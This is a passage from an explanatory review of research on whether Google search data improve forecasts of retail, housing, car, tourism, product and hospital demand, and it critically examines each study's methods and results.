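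Useless categories would also pass fairly often. Adjusted R², the measure of fit used, rises for about a third of useless variables when observations are independent, and some of those will also lower the test error by luck. The non-food result is therefore no evidence that searches help in general. The food result is more promising, but the combinations overlap heavily, so one category that passed by luck could account for many of the 80.

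In one of the best examples, adding searches for baked goods and tobacco cut the MAE for food sales from 14.70 to 9.05 on a scale from 0 to 100. The error was 38% lower than that of the same regression without searches, and 28% lower than that of the best of the ten benchmarks. Nobody would have known in advance to pick those two categories. For non-food sales, the category that appeared in all the most improved nowcasts was "Magazines", for no obvious reason.

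Zubarev and Golovanova also made forecasts up to ten months ahead, and 38 combinations for food and 218 for non-food goods passed. But these equations use searches from the same month as the sales they forecast, and the procedure replaces only the unknown retail figures with estimates. A forecaster would therefore apparently need to know search volumes up to ten months in advance, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate real forecasts would be that far ahead.

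The English version of the study, *Forecasting Aggregate Retail Sales with Google Trends*, concludes that forecasts "can improve significantly" with search data. Some combinations did much better in the test, which supports that conclusion in a narrow sense, but a retailer would need to know beforehand which ones to use.

### US home sales one quarter ahead

Most people take months to buy a home, so searches should predict home sales further ahead than grocery sales. Wu and Brynjolfsson (2015), in *The Future of Prediction*, tested this with quarterly sales of existing homes in all 50 US states and the District of Columbia. Their benchmark used past home sales, past house prices, population, and terms for the state and season. They chose the search categories on data from 2006 to 2008 and tested the forecasts from the first quarter of 2009 to the third quarter of 2011, so their choice of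 categories did not rely on hindsight, as Varian and Choi's did.

| Quarter estimated | Average error, benchmark | Average error, with searches | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 17.4% | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| Next quarter | 18.5% | 17.2% | 7.1% |

Both reductions were statistically significant. The gain was larger for the true forecast than for the nowcast, whereas the nowcast gains more when searches only stand in for unpublished sales figures. Wu and Brynjolfsson suggest that buying or selling a home often takes more than a quarter, so searches in one quarter lead to sales in the next. They also point out that the benchmark is weaker at the longer horizon, which leaves more room for search data to improve it.

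Part of the 7.1% still comes from the publication delay. In the next-quarter forecasts, the benchmark's latest sales figure was from two quarters before the forecast quarter, while the latest search data was from one quarter before. A large estate agency that knows its own sales up to yesterday would have a smaller gap to fill, so it would probably gain less from search data.

Search data improved the forecasts most in states with many home sales and did not improve them in states with few. The search indexes may have been less noisy in states with more sales, but Wu and Brynjolfsson could not check this.

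They also compared their forecasts with those of the National Association of Realtors, the trade body of US estate agents. Over ten quarters, the Realtors' forecasts of next-quarter national sales had an average error of 11.0%, against 8.4% for the model with searches. This reduction of nearly 24% does not measure the effect of the searches alone, because the two forecasts also differ in other ways.

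If searches improved the national forecast by 7%, as they did for the states, the same model without them would have had an error of about 9.0% and still easily beaten the Realtors. The Realtors forecast too many sales in 20 of the 22 quarters from 2006 to 2011, by an average of 7.8% of actual sales, so even a crude correction for this bias might have removed much of the difference in error.

The test covered less than three years, in the aftermath of one of the largest housing busts in US history. It also compared the search model with only one statistical benchmark. An average error of 17% is large, and exponential smoothing might have done better, as it did for motor vehicles. Schaer and colleagues also cite work on housing by Limnios and You, who found no improvement from searches.

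### Car brands from one month to two years ahead

Car buyers also take time to decide, and manufacturers have to plan production long before a sale. *Forecasting German Car Sales Using Google Data and Multivariate Models* (Fantazzini and Toktamysova, 2015) forecasts monthly registrations in Germany for ten brands, including Volkswagen and Jaguar, between 1 and 24 months ahead. It tests 34 models, some with searches for the brand and some without, on the period from October 2008 to June 2014. The models without searches could also use data from 2001 to 2003, before Google's series begins.

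Fantazzini and Toktamysova conclude that models that used search data did better for most brands and horizons, but their detailed results are less favourable for short-term forecasts. Up to about a year ahead, the best model without search data tended to beat the best model with it, and at the shortest horizons even the naive forecast was hard to beat. For half the brands, their test could not distinguish between most of the models at horizons up to 10 or 12 months. Models with search data generally did better only beyond 12 months.

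In forecasts six months ahead, the benefit of search data depended on the brand and on whether the data were seasonally adjusted. With seasonally adjusted data, and including some more flexible models added later, a model with searches was the most accurate for three of the ten brands. With unadjusted data, which production planners normally use, a model with searches was the most accurate for six.

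For Opel, searches cut the typical error in the unadjusted data from about 3,880 cars a month to 3,370, or 13%. For Volkswagen, the best linear model had a typical error of about 6,950 cars with searches and 6,760 without. Both errors were far smaller than the naive forecast's, which was about 12,400.

These comparisons use the best model of each kind, chosen after the results were known. A planner in 2008 would not have known which of the 34 models to use, and the best one often changed with the forecast horizon.

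An earlier section described the suspicion that these forecasts relied on future searches. Fantazzini and Toktamysova write that they used models with several linked equations so they could forecast searches as well as sales. The models that did particularly well at long horizons contained only past sales and past searches, so they should not have needed future data.

Even so, the evidence for the long-term gain is thin. The test period lasted 69 months, too short for three separate 24-month periods, so most of the two-year forecasts overlap and many cover the same slump and recovery. If searches happened to turn before sales just once, around the financial crisis, that could have made the long forecasts look good for several years.

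Researchers found a larger gain for Honda's monthly sales in the US. They fitted regressions on data from January 2004 to August 2017 and tested them on the following 18 months. Their forecasts had errors up to 27% lower than those of a benchmark based on sales one month and twelve months earlier, the same kind of benchmark that Varian and Choi used.

The best of these forecasts used only the previous month's searches for Honda's four best-selling models, with no past sales. The 27% gap is therefore between searches and past sales, and doesn't measure how much adding searches would improve a forecast based on past sales. Holt-Winters also easily beat this kind of benchmark in the earlier car test, and a gap of this size over 18 months could be partly luck.

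The choice of search terms mattered more than the choice between searches and past sales. With same-month searches for "Honda" alone, the MAE was 16,797 cars. With searches for the names of the four models, it was 7,564, and excluding searches that contained words such as "repair", "tires" and "used" reduced it to 7,184. Adding words that suggest an intention to buy, such as "dealers", did not help.

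Other results for car sales also conflict. Schaer and colleagues cite Carrière-Swallow and Labbé, who found that searches improved nowcasts, and Barreira and colleagues, who found little support for using searches.

Among forecasts up to three months ahead in these markets, search data most clearly improve those of next-quarter home sales. The German results give little reason to expect a gain for cars at the same horizon. The retail tests provide little evidence on this because they were nowcasts or appear to have used searches made after the forecast date. All the car, housing and retail tests end by February 2021, before people began asking chatbots about purchases.

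### Tourist arrivals and hotel stays

Tourism should also suit search data, because many travellers plan months ahead and search for the destination by name. In an early example, Varian and Choi modelled monthly visitors to Hong Kong from nine countries, using past arrivals and searches for Hong Kong in the visitors' home country. Their regressions explained an average of 73% of the variance, excluding Japan, where the fit was poor. But they made no forecasts and did not report how well past arrivals alone would have fitted the data.

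Bangwayo-Skeete and Skeete (2015), in *Can Google data improve the forecasting performance of tourist arrivals?*, forecast tourist arrivals in five Caribbean destinations using searches for "hotels and flights" from the three main countries that visitors came from. Their method, mixed-data sampling, relates monthly arrivals directly to weekly searches, so it keeps any differences between weeks that a monthly average would lose.

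Bangwayo-Skeete and Skeete report that their model with search data beat a seasonal ARIMA model and a plain autoregressive one in most experiments with twelve-month forecasts. By Schaer and colleagues' count, it did so for only a third of the destinations. The two counts may differ because one destination can appear in several experiments. It is also unclear whether the forecasts treated future searches as known, which matters a great deal twelve months ahead.

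A test on another island destination found a much larger gain. In *Where Should We Go?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cevik (2020) forecast arrivals from the US to The Bahamas. A model with travel searches was about 30% more accurate than ARIMA and more than 20% more accurate than a model that used only past arrivals, income and relative prices.

The second figure is the better guide to the value of searches, because some of the 30% came from income and prices. It is still large compared with the gains for homes and retail, but it covers visitors from one country to one destination. The test across 74 countries described earlier found no general gain.

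Studies of hotels have reached different conclusions. According to Schaer and colleagues, Pan and colleagues improved forecasts of demand for hotel rooms with search data in 2012, while Pan and Yang found no statistically significant difference in 2016. The two results may be compatible, since a forecast can have a lower error without the difference being significant. A hotel also has its own advance bookings, which a tourist board usually lacks. Search data would be worth using only if they made forecasts based on those bookings more accurate, and many guests have probably already booked by the time a forecast for next week is due.

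Some newer work focuses on better ways to use search data. *Forecasting tourism demand with an improved mixed data sampling model* combines daily searches with a seasonal ARIMA model to forecast monthly arrivals in Hong Kong from mainland China. The new model did significantly better than its benchmark, but it also handles past arrivals differently, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the searches.

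Schaer and colleagues report that Rivera's tourism forecasts with searches beat the benchmark twelve months ahead but not at shorter horizons, which resembles the result for German cars. Rivera also found that Holt-Winters smoothing did better than forecasts with searches. A hotel manager planning next month's staff could therefore get little from search data, and could probably do at least as well with Holt-Winters.

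## Tests of search data on single products

A shop orders particular products, so it needs a forecast for each one. These are harder to make than forecasts for a whole market, because fewer people search for a single product, which makes its search index noisier, and many products stay on sale for only a year or two. Search data can help most with products not yet on sale, because they have no past sales to forecast from.

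### Films, games and songs before release

*Predicting consumer behavior with Web search* (Goel, Hofman and colleagues, 2010) reports the tests on films, video games and songs described earlier. Adding search data generally improved forecasts based on other public data. The paper describes the improvement as "modest to dramatic", though Goel had called it generally modest a year earlier. Only the films and games were certainly new products, since a song already in the chart has earlier ranks to forecast from.

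Before a film opens, a forecaster may know its genre, advertising budget and number of screens, but these mostly describe what the studio and the cinemas have done. Searches show how the public has responded before there are any ticket sales to measure.

Kim and Hanssens (2017), in *Advertising and Word-of-Mouth Effects on Pre-launch Consumer Interest and Initial Sales*, measured how much search data adds to revenue forecasts for 137 films in the US. Their base model predicted the logarithm of opening-week revenue from the film's characteristics, its opening-week advertising and its number of screens. They then added searches for the film from three weeks before its release. They fitted each model on 96 randomly chosen films, forecast the other 41, and repeated this 100,000 times with new random splits.

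Adding searches cut the average error from 3.49% to 3.20% of the logarithm of revenue, a fall of about 8%. If the model measured revenue in dollars, a typical overestimate for a film that took $20 million would be a forecast of about $36 million without searches and $34 million with them. Kim and Hanssens call the improvement substantial, but a studio would still be very unsure how much its film would take on opening.

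The correlations for films show why search data suits new products. Opening revenue had a correlation of 0.60 with searches before release and 0.92 with the number of screens. But the correlation between searches and screens was only 0.41, so much of the information in the searches was not already in the number of screens. Controlling for screens, the partial correlation between searches and revenue is about 0.63, three times the figure in the earlier shoe shop example, although the raw correlation was higher in that example.

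A partial correlation of 0.63 could cut the typical error by about 22%. The actual gain was smaller, probably in part because advertising and the film's characteristics contained some of the same information as the searches. Kim and Hanssens also used searches to help estimate the number of screens in the base model, so their forecasts "without" searches contained some search information. The full contribution of searches may therefore be larger than 8%.

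Advertising explained only some of the interest in a film. When a studio spent 1% more on advertising in one week, searches rose by about 0.19% in total over four weeks. When bloggers wrote 1% more posts, searches rose by 0.64%. A studio that knows its own advertising plan can therefore still learn from searches. However, adding the number of blog posts to the base model raised the error slightly, to 3.51%.

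Kim and Hanssens put the films' search indexes on a common scale by using a chain of anchor terms that ran from "mac os" to "imdb". The adjusted indexes showed a large difference in interest between *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* and *Zombieland* that would not have been visible in the raw indexes.

Kim and Hanssens split the films at random rather than by date, so the model could learn from films that came out after the one it was forecasting. This weakness applies to the forecasts both with and without searches, so it probably affects the size of the errors more than the difference in error between the two.

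Studies disagree about how early the useful searches appear. Kim and Hanssens found that searches one or two weeks before release improved the forecasts more than searches three weeks before. Google (2013) told its advertising customers that search patterns four weeks before release had the strongest link to what filmgoers intended to do. It also said that trailer searches at that point, together with the season and whether the film belonged to a franchise, could predict opening-weekend revenue "with 94% accuracy". That figure covers all three predictors together, so it does not show how much the searches contributed. The season and franchise alone would probably be enough to predict a strong opening for a sequel to a hit if the sequel came out in July.

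Kulkarni (2010), in *Using Online Search Data to Forecast New Product Sales*, also found that searches helped forecast opening weekends and that combining them with advertising improved the forecasts further. Schaer and colleagues excluded pre-launch forecasts from their critical review but described the findings in that area as promising.

Films and games are unusual among new products, though, because they have distinctive titles and studios spend months making people curious about them. Few people search for an ordinary new product, such as a saucepan, before it reaches the shops.

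### New clothes

Shoppers rarely know a new garment's name before it goes on sale, so searches for the name can't help much with forecasting. *Well Googled is Half Done* (2021) instead uses searches for words that describe the garment, which might include "yellow" and "cotton" for a yellow cotton dress. It feeds the Google Trends series for these words, along with a picture and description of the garment, into a transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input matter most. The network predicts the garment's whole sales curve at once, without data from the first weeks of sales.

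According to the 2025 survey *New Fashion Products Performance Forecasting*, this was the first model for new fashion products to use outside signals such as Google Trends. An earlier network by Ekambaram and colleagues used pictures, descriptions, release dates and discounts, but no search data.

Searches for general words can show that yellow is becoming popular, but not which of two yellow dresses will sell. The network has to predict that from their pictures and descriptions. It also has to learn the link between searches and sales from older garments, and that link may change with fashion.

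### Food, cookware and headphone makers

Once a product has been on sale for a while, search data is useful only if it improves on forecasts based on past sales. Boone, Ganeshan and colleagues (2018), in *Can Google Trends Improve Your Sales Forecast?*, found that it did at an online retailer. The test covered four products from a seller of fine food and cookware, as Ganeshan describes in *What Can Google Trends Tell Managers About Predicting Sales?* The researchers fitted one model with search data and one without to sales from 2012 to 2015, then compared the models' weekly forecasts for 2016.

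| Product | Search terms | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Appetiser | "Antipasto", "Hors d'oeuvres" | 3.65% |
| Speciality meat | "Summer sausage" | 3.76% |
| Wine and cheese gift | "Gifts for colleagues" | 5.33% |
| Cookware | "William Sonoma coupon" | 7.66% |

Search data reduce forecast error by about 5% on average. A retailer that holds spare stock in proportion to its typical forecast error could hold about 5% less, which would be worthwhile because the search data are free.

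But a year of weekly forecasts is too short to confirm a gain of this size for one product. By the same calculation as for the shoe shop, a true gain of 5% would need about 150 weekly forecasts to have an even chance of reaching statistical significance, and each product had about 52. All four products improved, which is more encouraging, because that would happen one time in 16 if searches were useless and each result were a coin toss.

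The researchers also chose the terms by trial and error with the retailer's product managers. If they looked at sales from 2016, the test year, they chose the terms partly using the data on which they tested the forecasts. Some of the gain may also be seasonal. Sales of the appetiser and searches for "Antipasto" both peak around Thanksgiving, so adding searches would improve any benchmark forecast that did not fully account for the holiday.

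Schaer and colleagues question how useful the result is for managing stock, because the forecasts looked only one period ahead.

Searches for a retailer can also rise without any rise in sales. Ganeshan writes that the search index for the clothing company L.L. Bean jumped from 9 to 100 in January 2017, after President Trump urged people to buy from it. Some customers planned a boycott in response. Searches for the department store Nordstrom also surged when Trump criticised it, but its co-president said the effect on sales was negligible. In the invented shoe shop model from earlier, which adds 0.2 pairs for each index point, a jump from 9 to 100 would add 18 pairs to the forecast.

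Fritzsch, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Can google trends improve sales forecasts on a product level?*, studied only two products, both from the audio company Sennheiser. They used weekly data from January 2015 to December 2016 and added Google searches for the company and the products to standard forecasting models. They found evidence that the searches could improve forecasts. But two years of data include only two Christmases, too few for any model to learn the seasonal pattern well, and the searches may have helped by making up for that.

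Wu, Xu and Bach (2023), in *Using Google Trends to predict and forecast avocado sales*, predicted sales of Hass avocados in several US regions. Their benchmarks already included information about each region's population and the industry. Adding search data improved the predictions for conventional avocados, and sorting the searches into categories improved them further. Search data did not improve the predictions for organic avocados.

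One possible reason is that most people who search for avocados buy conventional ones, so search volume is a poor guide to demand for organic ones. If so, a search index could help forecast sales of a product's main version but not sales of the many low-selling versions that retailers also need to forecast.

### Goods that people choose quickly

Schultz (2020), in *Forecasting Sales of Durable Goods*, tested whether search data still help forecast sales of goods that people choose fairly quickly. The study used purchases that 15,515 German households recorded over 105 weeks in 2014 and 2015. It covered seven product groups: audio books, Blu-ray players, calendars, children's books, hi-fi systems, smartphones and televisions.

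The benchmark used the previous week's sales, the average price and a term for December. Schultz added the German search index for the product group, usually from one week earlier. The share of variance explained rose from 30% to 50% for children's books, but only from 20% to 23% for audio books and from 27% to 30% for smartphones. On average, the mean absolute percentage error was about 8% lower with searches. Schultz appears to have divided each reduction by the error with searches. Dividing by the benchmark's error, as is usual, would probably give a figure nearer 7%.

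These figures measure how well the models fitted the data used to estimate them. Schultz also fitted the models on 88 weeks, tested them on the other 17 and reported similar results, but those 17 weeks include at most one Christmas.

The benchmark also handled the season crudely. Its December term raised the forecast by the same amount in every week of the month, although shoppers start buying presents before December and buy most of them before the 24th. When Schultz added searches, the estimated December effect shrank in six of the seven groups. For hi-fi systems, it fell from 14 extra purchases a week to 3. Searches evidently carried much of the same seasonal information as the December term. A retailer with several years of sales could get much of that information from its own records, and Schultz acknowledges that monthly or seasonal terms might explain the same movements in purchases.

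The results also suggest how much warning searches give. Sales of audio books, calendars, hi-fi systems and smartphones best matched searches from the same week. Sales of Blu-ray players and children's books best matched searches from one week earlier, and sales of televisions best matched searches from three weeks earlier. Of these seven groups, only televisions would give enough warning to a shop that has to order three weeks ahead.

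### A whole shop's worth of products

Of the four studies of products already on sale, three cover two, four and seven products or product groups, and the fourth covers one kind of fruit. The researchers chose the products, and usually the search terms too, so a retailer that applied the same method to everything it sells might get worse results.

In *Leading Indicator Search for Time Series Forecasting*, Möller came close to testing search data on single products. He used about three years of sales of everyday goods at one store of a German retailer, and had 1,633 products after dropping those that sold only occasionally. An automated process split the product names into single words, so a Knorr cream sauce for roasting and braising produced "knorr", "rahmsauce", "braten" and "schmoren". Only 1,848 of the 9,274 words had any Google Trends data.

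For each product, Möller picked the word whose search volume had the highest correlation with the product's sales and added that volume to an ARIMA model. The forecasts improved for 51% of products and got worse for 49%.

Tossing a coin 1,633 times could easily give the same split. Useless signals would probably have done slightly worse, because estimating their coefficients adds error, so some of the words may have carried information. But a retailer that added search data to every forecast would improve the forecasts for about half its products and worsen the rest, with no obvious way to tell beforehand which would improve.

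A high correlation did not predict which products would benefit, as one would expect if many of the correlations were coincidental. Searches helped more often when sales and searches both had a strong seasonal pattern. Möller suggests that searches may show an approaching season before sales do. The search data may also have supplied a seasonal pattern that the ARIMA model had failed to capture from three years of data.

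This result may differ from the earlier ones for two reasons. People who know a product can probably find better search terms than a program that splits up its name. For a wine and cheese box, one such term is "gifts for colleagues", which does not appear on the packaging. Researchers who test only a handful of products are also more likely to get a favourable result by luck, and journals are more likely to publish favourable results. The available tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

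Search data may not improve forecasts even with a good search term. Schaer and colleagues cite work by Jun and colleagues, who could not improve forecasts for netbooks or the Nintendo Wii games console by adding search data. The Wii's name is so distinctive that a poor choice of search term is unlikely to explain the Wii result.

### The test on 78 video games

Video games should also suit search data, because each has a distinctive title that fans look up online. Schaer and colleagues used them in the most careful published test on single products. They collected worldwide weekly sales of physical copies for 78 games launched after November 2005, including *Call of Duty* and *FIFA* games. The records ran to February 2015 at the latest, with a median of 160 weeks per game. The researchers ended each record once 95% of the copies had sold, because many of the later weeks had no sales.

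They fitted an ARX model with up to six past weeks of sales and recent weeks of searches for the game, and compared it with the same autoregressive model without searches. They also made forecasts with ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the naive method. They trained each model on a moving window of 20 to 52 weeks and then forecast one, three or six weeks ahead.

The table gives the average MAE relative to that of the naive forecast, so values above 1 are worse.

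| Forecast | 20-week window, 1 week ahead | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 52-week window, 1 week ahead | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model with searches | 1.188 | 1.184 | 1.252 | 1.005 | 1.007 | 0.985 |
| Autoregressive model | 1.147 | 1.211 | 1.339 | 1.001 | 1.023 | 0.999 |
| ARIMA | 1.069 | 1.075 | 1.098 | 1.094 | 1.095 | 1.097 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.066 | 1.072 | 1.090 | 1.038 | 1.045 | 1.040 |
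| Naive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two rows are the matched comparison. Adding search data made one-week-ahead forecasts worse, by 3.6% with the short window and 0.4% with the long one. It improved three-week-ahead forecasts by about 2% with either window, and six-week-ahead forecasts by 6.5% with the short window and 1.4% with the long one. Schaer and colleagues reported an average gain of about 2.8% and found no evidence that it was statistically significant.

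Searches helped more at longer horizons, even though the forecaster has to use older search data, but the autoregressive benchmark also got worse. With a 20-week window, its error six weeks ahead was 34% larger than the naive forecast's. Adding searches reduced that gap to 25%, so the naive forecast was still more accurate.

In the short window, there were too few weeks of data to estimate either autoregressive model well, and both had errors well above those of the simpler methods. With 52 weeks, they were about as accurate as the naive forecast. The error of exponential smoothing, which has fewer parameters to estimate, changed much less.

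Schaer and colleagues report that the model with searches never came first when they compared it with all the benchmarks, but their averages show one exception. With the 52-week window and a six-week horizon, the search model's average error was the lowest of the five forecasts and 1.5% below the naive forecast's. The difference was not statistically significant, but this setting is the closest to what a shop with a year of data and a distant supplier would need.

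Giving the model searches from the same week as the sales, as in a nowcast, made little difference. With the 20-week window, the relative error fell from 1.188 to 1.145, almost the same as the 1.147 of the autoregressive model, which used no searches. With the 52-week window, the error barely changed.

The researchers suggest that the naive forecast did so well because game sales are noisy and jump when interest revives. These jumps are very hard to predict from past sales. Searches may not give much warning of them either, because people may search for a game and buy it in the same week.

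### Early and late in a game's life

Schaer and colleagues had expected searches to be most useful soon after launch, when sales spike often and customers are still deciding whether to buy. They tested this with forecasts three weeks ahead from a 20-week window. The figures are again relative to the naive forecast.

| Weeks after launch | With searches | Same model without searches | Exponential smoothing |
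|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 35 | 1.665 | 1.560 | 1.046 |
| 36 to 43 | 1.308 | 1.292 | 1.119 |
| 44 to 51 | 1.200 | 1.184 | 1.046 |
| 52 onwards | 1.110 | 1.161 | 1.071 |

Search data made the forecasts about 7% worse in the earliest period and 1% worse in the next two. It helped only after the first year, when it cut the error by about 4%. Even then, exponential smoothing and the naive forecast were both more accurate.

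The test leaves out the first weeks after launch, which matter most to a games shop. The model needs months of data before it can make its first forecast, so the results start in week 28. The table therefore cannot show whether searches help in the first few weeks, when the studies of new products suggest they should.

### What the stronger models were not given

Schaer and colleagues used search data only in the autoregressive model, and they acknowledge that this could make the comparison with exponential smoothing and ARIMA unfair. They did this because they wanted to select useful lags automatically for many products, and the lasso, which can do that, does not combine easily with the other two methods.

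The experiment therefore does not show whether adding searches would improve exponential smoothing. The small gain for the autoregressive model suggests that any improvement would be modest, but it could be larger or smaller than 2.8%. The researchers also tested only linear models and do not claim that their results apply to other products.

Another test on games reached a similar conclusion. In *Evaluating the Use of Internet Search Volumes for Time Series Modeling*, Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi studied 96 games with between 21 and 279 weeks of sales each. They tested whether past searches helped to explain current sales beyond what past sales explained. Searches did so for 20 games, or 21%, at the 5% significance level. About five would have passed by chance, so searches probably did contain some information about sales for a minority of games. They found no clear pattern in which games these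 were; the group included *Far Cry* and *Call of Duty* games as well as fitness and racing games.

For 46% of the games, the link between searches and sales appeared within the same week, which is too late for an order.

They also forecast the last four weeks of each game's sales with and without searches. The model without searches had the smaller error for about 59% of the games. Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi describe this as a within-sample test. If the models were fitted to data that included those four weeks, the test should have favoured the model with searches because it is larger, so the result is somewhat worse for searches than it looks. For *Michael Jackson: The Experience*, a brief change in searches distorted the forecast while sales continued steadily.

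The two tests are not independent, because both use sales figures from the tracking company VGChartz, and many of the same games probably appear in both. VGChartz estimates sales from polls of shoppers and retailers. Kim and Hanssens chose not to forecast game sales because they doubted the accuracy of these estimates. Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi filled gaps in some of the records with smooth curves. If the company's own estimates are also smoother than real sales, the naive forecast would look more accurate than it is, and the data would lack some of the sudden jumps that searches might have predicted.

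## Tests of search data on hospital demand

A hospital's emergency department records every patient who arrives, even when it has no free beds, whereas the sales figures for video games were estimates. Staff can't treat Wednesday's patients on Tuesday, so managers need an accurate forecast for each day or week. Their forecasts are already fairly good because visits follow the calendar closely.

### What the calendar already predicts

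In *Predicting emergency department visits in a large teaching hospital*, Erkamp, van Dalen and de Vries (2021) forecast daily visits to a Dutch hospital's emergency department. They fitted their models to data from June 2016 to the end of 2018 and tested them on 2019. An ordinary Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday had about 89 visits. The model predicted 13.8% more on Mondays, 12.3% fewer on Sundays and 18.6% fewer in the third and fourth weeks of the summer holidays.

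A model with no predictors had a mean absolute percentage error of 12.2%. Adding the calendar reduced this to 8.72%, and adding the weather as well reduced it only to 8.68%. That last model used records of the actual weather, which a forecaster would not have in advance, but managers know the calendar long before they draw up a staff rota.

Other signals have little room to improve on the calendar model. If about 90 patients a day arrive independently of one another, the daily number varies by chance, so even a forecaster who knew the true average for every day would have an error of about 8.4%. The calendar model's error is already close to that. Searches could help mainly when something the calendar does not show, such as an epidemic, changes the average.

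### Daily visits in Chicago

In *Integrating Google Trends Search Engine Query Data Into Adult Emergency Department Volume*, Trevino, Malik and Schmidt (2022) studied Northwestern Memorial Hospital from July 2015 to June 2017, when it had a median of 242 adult emergency patients a day. They cite a survey in a US emergency waiting room, where 86% of participants had used Google in the previous week. About a tenth of the participants' searches concerned the hospital or the complaint that had brought them in.

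The researchers used their clinical experience to choose 17 search terms, including "hospital", "chest pain", "fever" and the hospital's name. Google supplied no data for two of them. With averages, lags and combinations of the other 15, they had 85 candidate signals. Their benchmark could include the day of the week, the month and the weather, but an automatic selection procedure kept only the day of the week.

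Adding search data lowered the MAE from 15.69 to 15.21 patients a day, or 3.1%, and the MAPE from 6.67% to 6.42%. A difference of half a patient a day would rarely change how many nurses a department needs. Trevino and colleagues also cite work by Tideman and colleagues at a Boston children's hospital, where search data reduced the error by only 1.67%.

The Chicago result doesn't show that searches added information beyond the calendar, because the selection procedure dropped the day of the week from the model with searches. Searches for "hospital" and emergency visits both differ between weekdays and weekends, so that model could have learned the weekly pattern from the search data. A matched comparison would have kept the day of the week in both models.

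The test was also easier than real forecasting. The researchers divided the days into ten groups and forecast each group with a model fitted to the other nine, so the models used data from days after the ones they were forecasting.

The searches would not have been available in time to plan staffing either. The final model used same-day searches, and a manager would not have complete data on those until the day was over. Visits had a correlation of 0.54 with same-day searches for "hospital" but −0.04 with the previous day's searches. The −0.04 is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.53 for a seven-day average of the same searches, so one of those two figures may be wrong.

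When the researchers forecast patient numbers separately for five levels of urgency, adding search data reduced the error for four of them but increased it by 2.8% for the second most urgent, which made up 40% of patients. They suggest that sicker patients may go to hospital without searching first.

### Weekly arrivals in Hong Kong

In *Accurate Forecasting of Emergency Department Arrivals With Internet Search Index*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested search data during an epidemic, when it should be more useful. They used 51 weeks of data from a large public hospital in Hong Kong during the swine flu pandemic, from July 2009 to June 2010. They fitted their models to the first 27 weeks and forecast arrivals one week ahead in the other 24.

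The researchers started with 20 search terms, such as "flu" and "honey" (a local remedy for sore throats), and used Google's suggestions to expand the list to 268. They compared each term's search volume with arrivals one to seven weeks later and kept nine terms with correlations of at least 0.3, positive or negative. These included "swine flu symptoms", "fever" and "dentist". They then added all nine series together into one index, including the three that had tended to fall when arrivals rose.

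The table shows the MAPE in the test weeks for five of the models. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and an extreme learning machine is a neural network with partly random weights.

| Model | Past arrivals only | With calendar and weather | With searches as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| ARIMA | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Neural network | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
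| Random forest | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Extreme learning machine | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Adding search data to calendar and weather data improved four of these five models. But the random forest reached an error of 3.0% using past arrivals alone, matching the best result with searches. Searches helped more on root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight. By that measure, the best forecast with searches was 13% more accurate than the best one without.

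Adding calendar and weather variables made the last three models in the table worse, probably because they had so little data. The first 27 weeks ended in mid-January, so the models had to forecast February through June without earlier data from those months. A hospital with several years of records would have a much stronger benchmark.

The choice of search terms may also have involved look-ahead. Fan and colleagues write that they calculated the correlations on the 27 training weeks, but their p-values (how easily chance could produce such correlations) are too small for that. For "fever", they report a correlation of 0.31 and a p-value of 0.04 after correcting for multiple tests, but with 27 weeks of data the p-value would be about 0.12 even before the correction. Most of their correlations and p-values fit 45 to 50 weeks of data, so they may have used some of the test weeks to choose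 the terms.

The timing was better than in Chicago, because the index used only searches from earlier weeks. A manager could have used it to adjust the next week's rota, but not one fixed a month ahead. Emergency staff told the researchers that they had to bring in extra people when staffing was wrong by more than 18%. By the researchers' count, adding search data would have cut such days from seven to five with linear regression, and from three to two with the extreme learning machine. The index might not work in another year, when few people would search for "swine flu clinic".

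### Flu admissions across the United States

Neither hospital study dealt with the zeros and noise in Google's data. Djorno and colleagues tested whether removing them improves forecasts of weekly hospital admissions for flu in the US as a whole, each state, and Washington, DC. They collected search data for about 500 flu-related terms in each place and cleaned it in three steps.

The researchers first grouped rare terms. They discarded terms with zeros in more than 99% of weeks and left those with zeros in 30% or fewer ungrouped. For the rest, an algorithm repeatedly merged the terms or groups whose search volumes moved most closely together. The researchers then obtained each group's combined search volume from Google. This reduced 8,841 sparse series to 341 with fewer zeros.

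Next they smoothed the noisiest series, 622 out of 1,155, without using future data. For each one they found the curve $s$ that minimises

$$\lambda\int s''(u)^2\,du+\sum_{t}\bigl(x_t-s(t)\bigr)^2$$

where $x_t$ is the search value in week $t$. The first part penalises sharp bends and the second penalises distance from the data. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother curve but flattens real peaks. The researchers fitted the curve to a moving window of past weeks and kept only its last point, so later searches could not affect the smoothed value.

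Finally, the researchers removed long-term trends, which can come from changes in Google's methods as well as in public interest. Depending on the type of trend, they subtracted a straight line or a curve, or used the change from one week to the next. They fitted the lines and curves only to data from before the test period.

Their benchmark was a simple ARIMA model, which predicted the change in admissions from the previous week's change and the previous forecast error. They added search data to the same model and refitted it every week on the latest 104 weeks. The test covered 80 weeks from October 2022 to April 2024, including two flu seasons. The table gives the average squared error divided by the benchmark's, so a value above 1 means the forecasts were worse than the benchmark's.

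| Search data added | Whole US | States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and with trends removed | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Raw search data made the forecasts worse than using no search data, raising the typical error by 24% nationally and 10% at state level. Cleaned search data lowered the typical error by about 35% nationally and 13% at state level. The researchers report these improvements as 58% and 24% because they measure squared error, while most of the earlier results use typical error.

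Most of the improvement over raw data came with grouping, but that step also cut the number of signals. The researchers kept the 2% of raw terms that correlated best with admissions before the test, or about 11 for each place, and the best 25% of cleaned series, or five or six for each place. With 104 weeks of data, estimating coefficients for 11 useless terms would add about 11% to the squared error, which probably explains part of the harm from raw data.

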